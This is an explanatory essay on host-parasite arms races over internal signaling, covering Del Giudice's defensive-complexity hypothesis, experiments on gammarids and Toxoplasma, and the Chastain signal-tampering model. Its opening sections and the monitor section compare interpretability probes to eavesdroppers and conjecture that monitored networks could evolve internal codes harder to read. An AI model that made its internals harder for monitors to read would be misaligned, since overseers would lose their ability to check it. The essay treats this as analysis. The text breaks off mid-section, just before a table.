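# What host-parasite arms races over internal signaling predict about monitored neural networks

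## The question and the background it needs

Host-parasite arms races over internal signaling are one proposed explanation for why hormones, nerve signals and immune signals are so complicated. An internal signal is a molecule, or a pattern of activity, that carries information from one part of an organism to another. Many parasites hijack these signals by producing, blocking or altering them, so that the host does something that helps the parasite and often dies as a result. The hypothesis is that if simple signals are the easiest to hijack, hosts whose signals happen to be a little harder to hijack will leave more descendants. After enough generations, the species will have signaling machinery more complicated than ordinary signaling requires.

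The argument can be extended to artificial neural networks, which also pass information between internal parts. Researchers build tools that read those parts to catch a model doing something it should not, and attackers craft inputs that push the same parts off course. A network monitored or attacked this way might change as hosts did, so that its internal code becomes more spread out and harder to read. This conjecture rests on analogy and could fail even if the biology is entirely right, because it requires monitoring to affect which versions of the network people keep.

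For both steps, phrases like "deliberately complex" are shorthand. They mean that variants which were harder to hijack came to outnumber the rest, not that any host designed its hormones to confuse parasites. This changes the prediction, because a designer could make a signal as obscure as possible, whereas selection favors extra complexity only until running it reduces the host's fitness more than parasites do.

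### Signals and hijacking

A chemical signal begins when one cell releases a molecule, which crosses a narrow gap to the next cell or travels in the blood until it meets a receptor, a protein whose shape fits it. When the molecule binds to the receptor, it starts a chain of reactions inside the receiving cell, and the cell responds, for example by firing, releasing a hormone of its own or switching on a gene. The response doesn't depend on where the molecule came from, so a parasite that can raise the amount of the right molecule can trigger the same response.

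Del Giudice (2019), in *Invisible Designers*, gives the example of gammarids, small crustaceans that carry parasitic worms. The worms cause the gammarid to make more serotonin, a molecule that nerve cells use as a signal. The animal becomes sluggish, moves toward light and is worse at escaping, which exposes it to the predators the worms need to reach. Injecting an uninfected gammarid with serotonin produces the same behavior. When one molecule triggers a whole set of behaviors, a parasite can produce them all by changing the level of that molecule.

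Many signals are more complex than that, even in small animals. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes a maggot neuron that fires faster the further the body stretches. It has 130 inputs and 200 outputs, though it signals only this one fact about the body.

Some parasites read signals without changing them. Gut bacteria such as *Salmonella* sense a rise in the host's stress hormones and respond by growing faster and becoming more virulent. Del Giudice calls this eavesdropping and argues that a complicated code makes both eavesdropping and forgery harder. Eavesdropping matters for the comparison with AI because most of the tools people use on neural networks only read internal signals.

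Hijacking could reshape hosts only if it were common and long-lasting, and it seems to have been both. According to *Host Manipulation, Gene Editing, and Non-Traditional Model Organisms* (2022), every animal species has probably evolved alongside at least one parasitic species. Del Giudice estimates that host manipulation evolved independently at least 20 times, and fossil ants show that it was already well established 30 to 50 million years ago. The review *Neural strategies in parasitic manipulation* reports that unrelated parasites have also come to target similar neural pathways. Several kinds of parasite would therefore have put pressure on those pathways.

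It is less certain how many of the reported cases are real manipulation. In *The missing link in parasite manipulation of host behaviour*, Herbison, Lagrue and Poulin (2018) argue that most studies of the mechanism never connect the parasite to the chemical changes in its host. Illness alone can make an animal behave oddly, so without that connection nobody can tell whether the behavior is a parasite's adaptation or a side effect of the illness.

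### Selection and gradient descent

Natural selection works without foresight on a population whose members differ, pass on their differences, and reproduce at different rates. Suppose one variant of a receptor consistently gives its carriers 1 percent more surviving offspring than a rival variant does. The ratio of that variant to its rival then grows by a factor of 1.01 each generation, or about 21,000 over a thousand generations. A variant that began in one animal in a thousand would by then be in about 95 percent of them.

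Neural networks change by a different route. A network consists of simple units joined by weights, which are adjustable numbers. Each unit takes the outputs $x_i$ of other units, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$ and passes the total through a fixed function $f$:

$$a = f\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big)$$

The result $a$ is the unit's activation on that input. The unit is crude compared with the maggot's stretch neuron, and the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio told Quanta Magazine that artificial neurons are "caricatures of biological neurons".

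Training starts from a loss $L$, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. Gradient descent computes, for every weight, how $L$ would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The procedure repeats this over a great many batches of examples.

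A mutation is a blind change to an organism, and only the number of surviving offspring shows whether it helped. Gradient descent uses the network's full wiring to calculate which way to move each weight $w$ before changing it. That calculation depends only on the loss $L$, so an observer whose readings never enter $L$ contributes nothing to $\partial L/\partial w$, however closely the observer looks. People also select among networks more crudely, by training several, testing them and discarding most, which looks much more like breeding. "Selection pressure" here covers both processes and means anything that makes some variants of a system more likely to survive than others.

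### Activations, probes and monitors

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside neural networks. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares its goal to a highly precise MRI scan of a model. Anyone who runs a network can record every activation, but it is hard to work out the representation, which is the way those numbers encode information.

A probe is a small classifier that detects one property from a network's activations. A commenter on Quintin Pope's LessWrong post *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021) gave the example of training a classifier on all of an AI's activations to detect whether it is thinking about blueberries. A separate, much simpler image classifier with the same field of view provides the labels by marking when blueberries are in sight. In the simplest case, the probe multiplies each activation by its own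 weight, adds the results and outputs "blueberries" when the sum passes a threshold.

The same commenter pointed out that the AI may be imagining blueberries without looking at any, in which case the training labels will be wrong. More generally, a probe finds a correlation, and a pattern of activation can accompany a thought without affecting what the network does next.

A monitor is any system that watches a model's activations, written reasoning or outputs and flags something in them. A probe becomes part of a monitor once someone sets it to raise an alarm. The monitor is like an eavesdropper in biology, except that the people running it usually also built the host, which here is the model. Someone who edits activations to change what a model does is closer to the worm that infects the gammarid.

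### Where the idea came from

The question about brains goes back to *Host Manipulation by Parasites*, a 2012 edited book. Each of its eleven chapters ends with an afterword, nearly always by an expert on animal behavior from outside parasitology, a feature Hurd (2012) praised in *Review of "Host Manipulation by Parasites"*. Most of the field looked at manipulation from the parasite's side. Richard Dawkins did too in his foreword, which Cloutier (2013), in *Host manipulation by parasites*, says returned to his idea of the extended phenotype, in which an infected animal's behavior is partly an expression of the parasite's genes.

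In their afterword, Read and Braithwaite considered manipulation from the host's side. A host, they wrote, can kill the parasite or counter the manipulation itself, either by making its behavior harder to take over or by recalibrating to allow for the interference. Immunologists study how hosts kill parasites, but Read and Braithwaite said biologists knew next to nothing about how hosts counter manipulation. They then asked the question that started the later work, in a passage that Del Giudice quotes at length: "How much of our neural complexity is a necessary defense against manipulative invaders?" They asked the same about the brain's redundancy, which might keep the whole working while part of it is under attack, and about its intricate wiring process during development, which might keep pathogens from rewiring it.

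They expected these questions to become central to neuroscience soon, but that did not happen. Theorists had already approached parts of the problem differently. Salathé and Soyer modeled signaling networks under parasite interference in 2008, and Chastain and colleagues called a similar idea about immune signals "defensive complexity" in 2012. *Parasites: evolution's neurobiologists* (Adamo, 2013) compared parasites to neuroscientists as manipulators of behavior. But Del Giudice, a psychologist then at the University of New Mexico, knew of nobody who had followed up the afterword when he published his own paper seven years later.

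That paper sorts possible defenses into four groups: keeping parasites out of the brain, making manipulation more demanding for the parasite, making signals complex, and making the system robust to interference. Del Giudice set out to pick candidates for study and did not show that any of them works as a defense. He calls the hypotheses "necessarily speculative". He also writes that selection for defensive complexity produces signals that are hard to decode "for parasites, but also for the neuroscientists who study them", which bears directly on interpretability. The neuroscientists played no part in the selection, but they have to decode the same signals.

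In August 2019, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander brought the idea to a much wider audience with a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe Your Zoloft Stopped Working Because A Liver Fluke Tried To Turn...* Alexander rightly added that in an arms race, the present size of a threat is a poor guide to how much defense a species has evolved against it, just as two hostile countries can be at peace and still keep large armies. This makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an animal free of manipulation could be either well defended or never threatened.

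Alexander was about equally enthusiastic and doubtful. He sometimes words claims more strongly than his source does, as when he describes parts of the body as "sculpted by evolution to be as hard as possible to understand or affect". He also raised an objection that Del Giudice's paper does not answer. Dopamine should be among the most valuable signals to hijack, so a dopamine system with a long history of defense should resist manipulation better than it does. Amphetamines raise dopamine effectively and, in his view, without much buildup of tolerance, and antipsychotics lower it just as reliably.

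### The exchange of 2021

On December 16, 2021, Pope published the post that produced the blueberry example, and parasites came up in the discussion under it. He argued that brains are surprisingly interpretable and that artificial networks could therefore be much more so. He used "interpretable" broadly, to cover both understanding the algorithms a system runs and changing its internal states to steer its behavior predictably.

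James Olds and Peter Milner found in 1953 that a current through certain regions of a rat's brain acts as a reward, and Robert Heath reported similar results in humans ten years later. Pope asked readers to imagine studying alien AIs under similar limits, with 1960s technology and at most ten electrodes per AI, each far larger than the circuits around it. Few would expect to find the reward signal, let alone in roughly the same place in each AI. Evolution did nothing to make brains readable, so people who want readable systems should be able to do better.

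The commenter Bunthut objected that brains are a special case. In this account, brains have a lot of redundancy because they must withstand blows to the head and parasites that would control them. That redundancy makes any one function hard to suppress, but it also lets a crude electrode work when placed in roughly the right area. Bunthut argued that artificial networks don't need this redundancy, and expected them to resemble the shortest possible program for a task, which is efficient and nearly unreadable.

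Pope replied that resistance to parasites should, if anything, make a brain less interpretable. He argued that brains have several reward centers that are easy to activate, even though these are a terrible idea for an animal that parasites are trying to control. He also disputed that brains are hard to suppress, citing an experiment that reversibly switched off learned fear in mice.

Pope was right to distinguish a blow to the head from a parasite, because only a parasite lineage adapts to the host's code. Spare copies protect against a blow even if they all use the same simple code, but identical copies are little help against a lineage that adapts to it. Having many copies may also make the code easier for an outsider to find.

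His reward-centers example, though, is also evidence against the biological hypothesis itself. If parasites shaped brains so thoroughly, we would expect selection to have closed this route. One answer is that selection closes only the routes parasites have used, and Del Giudice notes that most parasites, unlike an electrode, attack the brain with little or no anatomical precision. That explains Olds and Milner's rats, but not Alexander's amphetamines, which arrive through the blood as a parasite's chemicals might. The strong version of the hypothesis, in which every valuable signal is heavily defended, looks wrong.

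Pope also argued that artificial networks suffer internal disruption, and more often than brains do. Many train with dropout, a technique that silences randomly chosen units at each step. As the post explains, if each unit has a 10 percent chance of going silent, a concept stored in one unit disappears a tenth of the time. If the concept is spread over $k$ units, any one of which is enough, it survives with probability $1 - 0.1^k$, which reaches 99.9 percent at $k = 3$. A network can therefore develop a spread-out code without any adversary, so finding such a code is not by itself evidence of a defense against one.

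In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Pope rejected this style of argument, writing that "Evolution analogies are bad." He wrote that evolution and neural network training differ in many specific ways that predictably lead to different results. He also stressed that an optimizer with access to a system's internals controls the system better than one without, even if the person using the optimizer has no idea how the system works. A developer training a network has this access, but a parasite lineage has no such access to its host.

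## How parasites hijack a host's signals and how hosts could resist

### Routes of attack

A parasite can forge a signal by making the molecule itself and releasing it into the host, but few do. The best-known exception is the jewel wasp, which stings a cockroach in the brain. Its venom contains dopamine, a nerve signal that helps control movement and motivation, along with molecules that imitate opioids and others that block the receptors for octopamine, the insect counterpart of noradrenaline. The cockroach grooms itself for about half an hour while the wasp looks for a nest. It then becomes lethargic, lets the wasp bite off its antennae and follows it to the nest, where it lies still as food for the wasp's larva. Del Giudice points out that the wasp can make these molecules in quantity because it is not much smaller than the cockroach.

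Most parasites that manipulate their hosts are tiny by comparison, and they get the host to make the signal. *Toxoplasma gondii* is a single-celled parasite that infects rats, mice and other warm-blooded animals but reproduces sexually only in cats. Infected rats lose their aversion to the smell of cats and may approach it. The parasite produces an enzyme that cells need to make dopamine, and *The neurotropic parasite Toxoplasma gondii increases dopamine metabolism* (2011) found that infected cells release several times as much dopamine as uninfected ones. A parasite can also raise the level of a signal by keeping the host from clearing it. Wasp larvae that grow inside caterpillars, for example, raise octopamine levels by slowing its breakdown.

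Parasites can also change behavior less directly, through the host's immune system. Immune cells and nerve cells signal each other, which is why a sick animal sleeps more, eats less and loses interest in mating. A parasite that triggers the right immune response also gets the behavior that comes with it. One fluke makes its snail host release an immune signal that suppresses egg-laying, and the fluke can then use the energy the snail saves. *Parasitic manipulation and neuroinflammation* proposes something similar for a worm larva that settles in a gammarid's brain, where the brain's own defenses seem to cause the odd behavior. Only a few behaviors change, and the gammarid isn't generally ill. The changes appear some weeks after infection, once the larvae are ready to infect the birds that eat gammarids. A parasite that works through the immune system can only trigger responses the host already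 has, whereas a venom can make a cockroach behave in ways it otherwise never would.

Parasites can also change which genes a host's cells use. A virus of the moth *Lymantria dispar* carries a gene that the caterpillar's cells use to make an enzyme. The enzyme inactivates a hormone that controls the caterpillar's daily climbing and descending. The caterpillar climbs, dies high up and bursts, scattering virus particles below.

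These routes overlap, since an altered gene often works by altering a signal. They may also differ in how long their effects last. *Laser-based selective killing of a manipulative parasite reveals partial reversibility* describes an experiment in which a laser killed worm larvae inside living gammarids without harming the hosts. One to two months later, only some of the changes in the hosts had reversed. This suggests that some of the manipulation requires continued signaling by the parasite and some persists after the parasite dies.

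### Reading a signal and writing one

All of these parasites produce or alter their host's signals. The gut bacteria that grow faster when stress hormones rise only detect those signals, as do many sexually transmitted microbes that adjust their growth to the host's sex hormones.

Del Giudice treats reading and writing a host's signals as much the same problem, but reading is usually easier. A parasite can read the host's state from anything that varies with it, including a waste product that has no effect on the host, but to write a signal it has to change something the host's cells respond to. Reading also takes very few resources, because making a receptor requires far less than flooding the host with hormone. A defense that completely stops parasites from forging signals can therefore leave the host's state as easy to read as before.

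Writing also takes two forms. A parasite can produce a signal or block one, and the difference affects which signals are secure.

### Serotonin in gammarids and dopamine in rats

Del Giudice's argument that complicated signals protect hosts relies on a contrast between experiments in which a single molecule reproduces a parasite's effects and experiments in which it doesn't.

The evidence from gammarids is fairly solid. In *Multidimensionality in host manipulation mimicked by serotonin injection*, Perrot-Minnot, Sanchez-Thirion and Cézilly (2014) measured six traits: activity, response to light, response to gravity, attraction to other gammarids, use of refuges and metabolic rate. They calculated how far infection with the worm *Pomphorhynchus laevis* shifted each trait, then how far serotonin injections shifted the same traits in uninfected animals. The two sets of shifts correlated significantly,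 so the traits that infection changed most tended to be the ones that serotonin changed most. However, the correlation is based on only six points, and it compares the pattern of the changes, which could match even if one treatment were much stronger. The paper concludes that the many effects of infection come "at least partly" from disrupting one major mechanism.

A parasitic nematode also seems to change slugs' behavior through serotonin. Law reports in *Serotonin Involved in a Slug Host's Response to a Parasite* that infected slugs stop avoiding the nematode, and so do uninfected slugs given Prozac, which raises their serotonin.

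Raising dopamine in rodents' brains does not make them attracted to cats, as *Toxoplasma* does. Del Giudice reports that, if anything, it makes them more fearful. He favors the explanation that rodents have a more complicated signaling code than gammarids, in which a parasite needs only to raise serotonin. *Toxoplasma* might need to combine dopamine with testosterone and vasopressin, two hormones whose activity it also raises in male rodents, or to release its enzyme in a particular pattern.

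The same results have several other possible explanations. The simplest is that the rodent experiment did not reproduce the infection well. *Toxoplasma* forms long-lived cysts, and any dopamine it adds appears near those cysts over weeks. A drug that raises dopamine more generally could have a different effect in any brain where dopamine's function varies by region, whether or not parasites influenced how that brain evolved.

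Ordinary self-regulation could also explain this result. Nervous systems correct large deviations in their own chemistry, and an overcorrection after a sudden dose could make a rat more fearful. Del Giudice suggests that parts of this system may have evolved specifically to detect intruders. The rat experiment can't distinguish such a defense from a general-purpose mechanism for keeping levels steady.

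Alternatively, dopamine may be only a small part of what *Toxoplasma* does, in which case adding dopamine should fail even against a very simple code. Calvo-Urbano, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) provide the best recent evidence in *The role of parasite-produced dopamine in Toxoplasma gondii-altered host behaviour*. They put 85 rats, one at a time, in a pen whose corners held cat urine, rabbit urine, water and the rat's own bedding, and tracked each for two and a half hours. Some rats were uninfected. Others carried the ordinary parasite or one of three engineered strains, which made normal, medium or high amounts of the dopamine-related enzyme. Among rats with the engineered strains, time spent in the cat-urine corner increased with the amount of enzyme the strain made.

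This supports a role for the parasite's enzyme, and probably for dopamine, though the study did not measure dopamine in the rats' brains. But the ordinary strain, with a normal amount of enzyme, had the largest effect. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues think genetic engineering weakened the other strains in general, which is plausible but means that something besides the enzyme matters a great deal. The main analysis also leaves out one rat that spent more than 95 percent of its time in the cat's corner. That rat was infected with the engineered strain that made normal amounts of enzyme, and including it raises that group's average substantially. Two earlier studies in mice found no link between the enzyme and behavior, although Calvo-Urbano and colleagues object that deleting one of the parasite's two genes for the enzyme leaves the other working.

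Haloperidol, which blocks dopamine receptors, prevents the behavioral change in infected rats. This may be because the change requires dopamine, even if dopamine alone isn't enough to cause it, or because haloperidol weakens the infection, since the drug also acts against the parasite in cell culture. The American Society for Microbiology's *Toxoplasma Made Me Do It* (2026) still lists several possible mechanisms, including changes in dopamine, hormones and small RNA molecules that regulate genes.

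There is even some doubt about which behavior the dopamine was supposed to reproduce. Vet Candy's *Cat parasite reduces general anxiety in infected mice* describes an experiment in which infected mice became less wary of many threats, including cats. Calvo-Urbano and colleagues reply that mice get much sicker than rats from this parasite and are a poor model for subtle effects. If the mouse result does hold more widely, the contrast with gammarids shrinks, because *Infection with an acanthocephalan helminth reduces anxiety-like behaviour in crustacean host* reports a similar general loss of caution in infected gammarids. Both parasites might then be reducing anxiety in general, not just fear of a particular predator.

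*Differential influence of Pomphorhynchus laevis (Acanthocephala) on brain serotonergic activity* (Tain et al., 2007) compared two gammarid species in Burgundy. The parasitic worm *P. laevis* reverses the response to light in *Gammarus pulex* but not in *Gammarus roeseli*, a recent arrival in the region. Injected serotonin reverses it in both. The response can therefore be changed in the same simple way in both species, but the worm can't exploit this in *G. roeseli*, which resists manipulation without a more complex signal. This resistance may not be an evolved defense, since the worm has had little time to adapt to the new host.

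Similar behavior doesn't prove that the mechanism is the same. In *Caffeine pollution changes anti-predator behaviour in Gammarus pulex similarly to manipulative parasites*, Fritzsche, Otto and colleagues (2026) kept gammarids for 20 hours in water with a high or a low concentration of caffeine. The high concentration reduced their avoidance of light about as much as infection with another worm did, though both effects were small and the experiment had no caffeine-free group. This similarity doesn't imply that the worm secretes caffeine, which is why the six-trait comparison is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a single behavior.

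The contrast supports the idea that more dopamine alone isn't enough to make a rat behave like one infected with *Toxoplasma*. It provides little evidence about why, because it compares different molecules, hosts, parasites and behaviors, with about one case on each side. A fairer test would change the same signal in many related hosts and check whether those with more complicated signaling are harder to manipulate. One difficulty is that the same molecule may not change in the same direction in every host. In *Brain-encysting trematodes (Euhaplorchis californiensis) decrease raphe serotonergic activity in California killifish*, Helland-Riise, Vindas and colleagues (2020) found that brain parasites were associated with lower serotonin activity in that fish.

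### Four kinds of defense

Del Giudice's four families of defense all address manipulation. The last column below is an inference, based on how each defense works, about whether it would also stop an eavesdropper.

| Family | What the host might do | How parasites might respond | Does it stop a reader? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | Keep parasites and their chemicals out of the brain | Find weak spots or work from outside | Yes, for signals that stay inside |
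| Raise the cost | Require more of the molecule, or use a toxic one | Make the host produce it | No; a stronger signal may be easier to detect |
| Complicate the signal | Use combinations, timing or individual variation | Attack other steps, or evolve a more complicated forgery | Sometimes |
| Increase robustness | Keep working after part of the system fails | Attack a shared core or the feedback itself | No; extra copies give more places to read |

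The blood-brain barrier, a layer of cells that controls what passes from the blood into the brain, is the obvious way to restrict a parasite's access. It also pumps out some molecules, including dopamine, so a parasite outside the brain gains little by releasing dopamine into the blood. Some parasites can get around this barrier. *Multiomic interpretation of fungus-infected ant metabolomes during manipulated summit disease* describes a fungus that makes the barrier leaky in flies. Fluid from manipulated flies made healthy flies briefly hyperactive, which suggests that something in the fluid causes part of the manipulated behavior.

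A host can also restrict access with decoys. Several bacteria and fungi infect human cells by attaching to a surface protein called CEACAM1. Some immune cells carry a near copy, CEACAM3, and swallow microbes that attach to it. CEACAM3 is among the fastest-evolving human genes, as we would expect from an arms race. It is probably the survey's clearest example of a molecule shaped by parasites, but it protects against infection, and nobody has shown that the brain uses similar decoys against manipulation.

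A host can resist a parasite by making its signals take more energy to produce, because the parasite is smaller and has less energy to spend. If the host evolves fewer receptors or clears a hormone faster, so that the same response takes twice as much hormone, both have to make twice as much, but this uses a much bigger share of the parasite's energy. Signals can also be dangerous to handle. Dopamine, for example, breaks down into compounds that damage proteins and DNA, and only a few microbes can make or process it.

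Most parasites now work indirectly, and Del Giudice takes this as a sign that hosts long ago succeeded in defending themselves by making their hormones take more energy to produce. This is weak evidence, because getting the host to produce its own hormone saves a parasite energy whether or not the hormone ever became harder to make.

Robustness helps a host keep functioning after a parasite has got past its other defenses. Some robustness is passive. For example, the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has three types of neuron for sensing dangerous heat and can still escape after losing one type. Simulations described later suggest that parasites also select for wiring that still works after the loss of any one part. Other robustness is reactive, as when feedback pulls a disturbed signal back toward its normal level or shuts off a pathway that is behaving abnormally. A host could also compensate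 in advance. If a common parasite always raises serotonin, natural selection might lower the host's own serotonin, although an uninfected host would then have too little.

### How a complicated signal could resist forgery

Del Giudice lists several features of real signals that could make them harder to forge. Every one of them also has an ordinary use.

Animals have more than 100 neuropeptides, which are small protein-like signaling molecules, and several hundred receptors for them. In crustaceans, more than 30 substances adjust one small circuit that only controls the pumping and filtering of food. To manipulate a host, a parasite might have to target the right messengers in the right mixture. But having many messengers also lets an animal fine-tune a circuit and gives it backups.

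Whether many messengers make forgery harder depends on how the receiving cell combines them. Suppose a parasite lineage has a chance $p$ of evolving the ability to produce any given one of $k$ messengers, independently of the others. If the cell responds only when all $k$ are present, the chance that the lineage can forge the signal is

$$P_{\text{all}} = p^k,$$

and if any one of them is enough, it is

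$$P_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 3$, the chances are 0.1 percent and about 27 percent, so adding messengers protects the host in the first case and makes it more vulnerable in the second.

For a parasite that wants to block the signal, the formulas are swapped. If $p$ is now the chance that it can remove any given messenger, a signal that needs all three fails about 27 percent of the time, because losing any one of them blocks it. A signal that needs only one fails 0.1 percent of the time. In this simple model, complexity and redundancy are separate defenses that can work against each other, since complexity makes a signal harder to forge but easier to block, and redundancy does the reverse. Real messengers are not independent, however, and a parasite that reaches a control point upstream could raise or remove all of them at once.

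In co-release, a single neuron releases several chemical messengers. For example, *C. elegans* needs both serotonin and a co-released neuropeptide called NLP-3 for its full egg-laying behavior. A parasite would have to supply both to control egg-laying, perhaps in the right proportions and at the right times. The ordinary explanation for co-release is that different molecules act at different speeds. In the same worm, glutamate starts a search for food, while a neuropeptide released by the same neuron sets off the feedback that eventually ends the search.

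In convergent signaling, messengers from several sources act on one neuron, and each changes the effect of the others. This is common in the parts of the brain that control major hormones. Only the combination of neuropeptides carries the message, so this is called a combinatorial code. Its complexity hinders reading as well as forgery, because a forger has to reproduce the whole combination and an eavesdropper that can detect only one of the molecules learns little. The code also lets a cell respond differently to the same molecule in different circumstances, which would be reason enough for an animal to have it even without parasites.

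When a signal is sent in pulses, the same molecule can have opposite effects depending on its timing. The brain releases gonadotropin-releasing hormone, which controls reproduction, in bursts. Slow bursts favor the release of one reproductive hormone from the pituitary gland, faster bursts favor another, and a constant level shuts the system down. In female rats, two brief pulses of estrogen a few hours apart have as much effect as 24 hours of continuous exposure. To imitate such a signal, a colony of microbes would have to release a large amount of the molecule at once, stop together, and repeat this at the right frequency.

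Pulses also stand out from background noise better than small changes in concentration do. They can carry information in both their size and their timing, and some models find that they use less energy than continuous release. These advantages alone may explain why hosts use pulses. Pulses also give only partial protection against parasites. A parasite that benefits from a sterile host doesn't need to imitate the pulses of gonadotropin-releasing hormone, because keeping the level high would be enough. An eavesdropper that only needs to know whether the average level is high or low can ignore the timing.

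Del Giudice's most speculative proposal is that individuals differ in their signaling codes. One animal might need a slightly different mixture of messengers or pulse frequency than its neighbor. If a population has $k$ equally common codes, a parasite adapted to one has only a $1/k$ chance of matching the next host it enters.

Del Giudice gives good reasons to doubt that a parasitic microbe adapts its manipulation to each host after arriving, even though microbes reproduce quickly. A parasite that needs its host to be eaten benefits from better manipulation only when a predator eats the host, which happens once, so the thousands of generations that a microbe spends inside the host beforehand don't select for it. And a parasite that does adapt closely to one host becomes worse suited to the next.

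Individual differences in signaling may instead result from imprecise development. Even neurons that release the same hormone in the same brain differ from one another, and Del Giudice concedes that variation that evolved as a defense against parasites would look very much like variation that the body failed to prevent. Removing the parasites could help distinguish the two explanations. Birds targeted by cuckoos and similar species have variable egg markings, which help them spot foreign eggs, and they quickly lose that variety after escaping these parasites. If differences in signaling are a defense that also has disadvantages for the host, they should likewise shrink in populations where manipulation has stopped, while differences caused by developmental noise should not.

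### Why the core of the system becomes a target

Hosts can't separate all their signals, because an animal has to coordinate its behavior. If separate chemical pathways controlled feeding, mating and escape, a parasite would have to take over each one, but the animal would also struggle to stop feeding when it needed to escape.

A common compromise is the bow tie, in which many input pathways converge on a small set of shared processes, called the knot, and many output pathways fan out from it. The knot is a hub, a component through which many pathways pass. Connecting each of 20 inputs directly to each of 30 outputs takes $20 \times 30 = 600$ links, while connecting them all through one hub takes $20 + 30 = 50$. Pathways on either side can also change without disturbing the rest, as long as they still connect to the knot.

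The same arrangement lets an attacker reach all 30 outputs by taking control of one hub. Del Giudice notes that parasites tend to attack hubs. Their targets include serotonin, dopamine, cyclic AMP, which carries messages inside many kinds of cells, and a few proteins that switch on large groups of genes. Serotonin in gammarids fits this well, since one injection changed six traits together.

Bow ties also help answer the objection that valuable signals such as dopamine should be better protected than they are. A signal that coordinates the whole animal can't be split up or disguised without losing much of its value, so selection may leave it exposed and add protection around it, such as pumps and feedback. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because the theory can now explain heavily protected signals as the result of past attacks and exposed ones as hubs that the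 host couldn't change without too much harm. To be testable, it would have to predict in advance which signals are heavily protected and which are exposed.

### What defenses cost

Extra messengers need extra receptors, enzymes and neural machinery, all of which take energy to build and run. Each new part can also fail, and a mutation in one may disrupt pathways that used to be separate. Stronger feedback holds a signal steady against slow interference, but it makes the system less flexible. It can also become unstable when disturbances come quickly, which gives parasites another way to interfere.

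Small animals have the least capacity to defend their internal signals. Small neurons are noisier and can't fire quickly for long, and correcting the errors takes more energy or more neurons. Insects also often rely on a few "command" neurons to start complicated behavior. Del Giudice suggests that these limits help explain why the most striking manipulation happens in ants, snails and gammarids, and why no one has established a case of adaptive manipulation in humans beyond simple symptoms such as coughing. A large brain may be too complicated for a microbe to control.

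Ecology explains some of the same pattern. Few predators eat modern humans, so a parasite gains nothing by making a person easier to catch. Del Giudice himself calls rabies the main evidence against the idea that size protects us. The virus causes a coordinated set of symptoms in people, including agitation and fear of water, much as it does in other animals. These symptoms are probably a by-product of adaptations to other hosts, since people almost never pass rabies to each other. Even so, the human brain evidently isn't too complicated for a virus to push into an organized pattern of behavior.

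Hosts should also defend themselves less when manipulation reduces their fitness less. A worker ant doesn't usually reproduce, so if a rare parasite gets one worker eaten and doesn't spread through the colony, protection that takes a lot of resources isn't worth giving to every worker. Comparing social insects with solitary relatives that face similar parasites could test this.

Defenses can outlast the parasites that caused them. If a defense works so well that parasites switch to another route, it becomes a burden with no benefit. Selection can easily undo a change in the number of receptors on a cell, but not a feature that hundreds of other processes have come to depend on. Del Giudice calls such leftovers "frozen countermeasures", and some may since have taken on new functions. The idea is plausible, but it means that finding a useful modern function for a feature doesn't count against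 the hypothesis that it began as a defense.

Del Giudice calls his survey exploratory. Since 2019 it has drawn commentary, including the essay on Slate Star Codex, but apparently no direct test of whether complicated nerve or hormone signals evolved as a defense against manipulation. The newer work on *Toxoplasma* and gammarids examines how parasites manipulate hosts and does not establish what hosts evolved in response.

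Such a test looks feasible for at least some of the defenses. Del Giudice describes a 2019 experiment in which Hafer-Hahmann bred a parasitic flatworm for stronger or weaker manipulation of its host. The trait was highly heritable and changed quickly under selection. Del Giudice proposes doing the same with short-lived hosts, either by breeding them for resistance or by keeping some populations with a manipulative parasite and others without. If the exposed hosts became harder to manipulate, researchers could then check whether the hosts' internal signals had become more complicated, or whether the hosts, like *G. roeseli*, had kept the parasite from interfering with a signal that could still change their behavior.

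## A mathematical model of signals that are complex for defence

Without such an experiment, mathematics can still address the smaller question of whether complicated signaling could slow a parasite down at all. Chastain, Antia and Bergstrom modeled this as a game between a host and a population of parasites in *Defensive complexity in antagonistic coevolution* (2012). They later revised the argument and added genetic evidence in *Defensive complexity and the phylogenetic conservation of immune control* (2018). Most research on arms races examines how quickly each side can evolve. They propose that a host can also gain by making its opponent evolve more slowly.

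### The signal-tampering game

In this game, the controller represents the host and the adversary represents the parasites. A cue carries information about the state of the world, such as the presence of an infection. The controller's sensor turns the cue into internal signals, $S_1$ and $S_2$, and a set of rules called the control logic turns those signals into a response. The controller does best when nothing disturbs the signals. The adversary can raise each signal, lower it or leave it alone, but it can't change the cue or the response directly. Its payoff depends on the resulting response, and its gain need not equal the controller's loss.

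Chastain and colleagues had the immune system in mind, where many signals are cytokines, molecules that immune cells use to influence one another. Viruses already interfere with cytokines by making imitations of them, blocking them or changing how much a cell produces. The model therefore assumes that the adversary can produce any signal but does not know what any of the signals do, which Chastain and colleagues call the universal construction assumption. This sets aside every defense that works by making a molecule hard to produce, so the adversary's only remaining obstacle is learning which changes help.

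The learning happens through natural selection on the whole parasite population, not in any single parasite, so nothing records the combinations that failed.

The controller chooses its logic first and keeps it while the adversary evolves for many generations. That is reasonable for a mouse facing a virus, since viruses reproduce much faster, but it means the hosts in the model never evolve. The model also compares only logics that do the host's ordinary job equally well with the same minimal penalty, so the host gives up nothing for the protection. It can show that a complex logic would protect a host that already had one, but not that selection would produce such a logic, especially if the extra parts take energy to run.

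### Two signals on a grid

Two signals, each with three settings, give nine possible manipulations. The tables below show the parasite's fitness for each, meaning its average number of offspring relative to a parasite that changes nothing. Chastain and colleagues leave the size of the effects general, and these numbers use steps of 0.1. Under their simple logic, the grid is a slope:

| Simple logic | $S_2$ lowered | $S_2$ unchanged | $S_2$ raised |
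|---|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ lowered | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| $S_1$ unchanged | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| $S_1$ raised | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The parasites start in the middle. Lowering $S_1$ or raising $S_2$ helps them, and doing both helps most. A parasite with either change has more offspring than its rivals, so the change spreads, and the other change can then arise among the many parasites that carry the first.

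The complex logic has the same best combination, but the parasites can't reach it by way of small improvements:

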